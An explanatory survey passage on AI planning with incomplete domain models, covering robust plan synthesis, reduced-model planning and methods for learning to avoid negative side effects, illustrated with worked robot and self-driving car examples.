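A planner can't choose between plans using only the probability of "something new", because that probability doesn't specify what the new thing would do. Planning is easier if someone can identify where the model may be incomplete. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the modeller list possible preconditions and effects for each action and assign each one a probability. A precondition is a fact that must hold for the action to work. With K of these uncertain items, there are 2ᴷ ways to complete the model, and a plan's robustness is the total probability of the completions in which it succeeds.

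Suppose a robot has to open a door. Pressing a button opens the door but may require power, which is off, and pushing the door may also open it. The robot plans to press the button and then push. In Nguyen and colleagues' framework, an action that lacks a precondition does nothing, so the robot can still push if the press fails. The plan therefore fails only when the button needs power and pushing doesn't work. If each of these has a probability of one half, the plan's robustness is 3/4. If the modeller thinks the button needs power with probability 0.9, robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. These figures come from Nguyen and colleagues' abstract example.

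Repeating an action doesn't help here, because its preconditions are unknown but fixed. A plan becomes more robust by including actions that can fail for different reasons. In one experiment, robots had to load heavy containers, and for each manufacturer there was a 0.7 chance that none of its robots could lift them. Using robots from k manufacturers gives a robustness of 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.30 for one, 0.51 for two and 0.83 for five.

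Nguyen and colleagues translated the problem into one that an existing planner could solve. With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan when the required robustness was 0.3, and about nine minutes to find a 66-action plan when it was 0.4. The second plan used all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough, because the method ignored the cost of actions. In a test with satellites, the planner found no plan with a robustness of 0.7 within the 15-minute limit, although one existed. It also performed poorly when the researchers added gaps at random, because there were then fewer ways to improve a plan.

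Sometimes a planner deliberately uses an incomplete model to save time. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) considers planners that ignore some outcomes of each action and make a new plan if an ignored outcome occurs. In the paper's example, a robot on a pavement has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 2% chance when it moves slowly. If the model leaves out sliding, the robot has no reason to slow down, and if it slides, it has to stop and replan in traffic.

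Their method uses simulated samples to estimate the chance of reaching a dangerous state. It uses the full model where that chance is 25% or more, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. In tests on electric-car charging, a racetrack and sailing, they report that this significantly reduced replanning in dangerous states without affecting running time. This method and that of Nguyen and colleagues both deal with gaps that someone has already noticed. The first needs a list of features that mark a state as dangerous, and the second needs a list of possible preconditions and effects.

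### Side effects the model leaves out

A plan can also achieve its goal while causing harm that the model cannot represent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles. If the car's model covers only travel time and safety, driving fast through the puddle is the best plan under that model. The same survey describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the road. The cars were correctly programmed to avoid obstacles, but the developers had to add the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into moving.

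One remedy is for the agent to learn a penalty for side effects from people's feedback and add it to its existing model. In a method Saisubramanian and colleagues describe from their earlier work, the agent prioritizes its assigned task, and a number called the slack limits how much performance on that task it may give up to reduce side effects. Suppose a car's fastest route takes 20 minutes and splashes five people, another takes 21 minutes and splashes one, and a third takes 25 minutes and splashes nobody. With no slack the car takes the first route, with two minutes of slack it takes the second, and with five it takes the third.

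Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this method is unsuitable where a side effect could be dangerous, because it gives the task priority. Zhang and colleagues propose a more cautious method, in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes nothing it is unsure about. If there is none, it asks a person what it may change, and in a later version it stops if it can't avoid a side effect. Other methods penalise the agent for disturbing its surroundings, with the disturbance measured, for example, against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. These methods need less feedback, but they may discourage changes that people don't mind.

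Feedback can be expensive, biased or late. A learned penalty is also limited by how well the agent's state describes its situation. If the car's state doesn't record whether the road is wet, the car can't learn to slow down only for puddles. A complaint about splashing would teach it to avoid that street, or to drive slowly there, in all weather. The methods that penalise disturbance have the same limitation, because the agent can't measure a change in something its state leaves out.

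For such cases, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed that a person change the environment instead of the model. If a robot dirties a rug by pushing boxes over it, someone can move the rug, and the robot can keep using a model that ignores damage to rugs. This requires a person who notices the damage and can rearrange the surroundings. It also works poorly if the robot's model or policy changes often, because a new policy may cause damage somewhere else.
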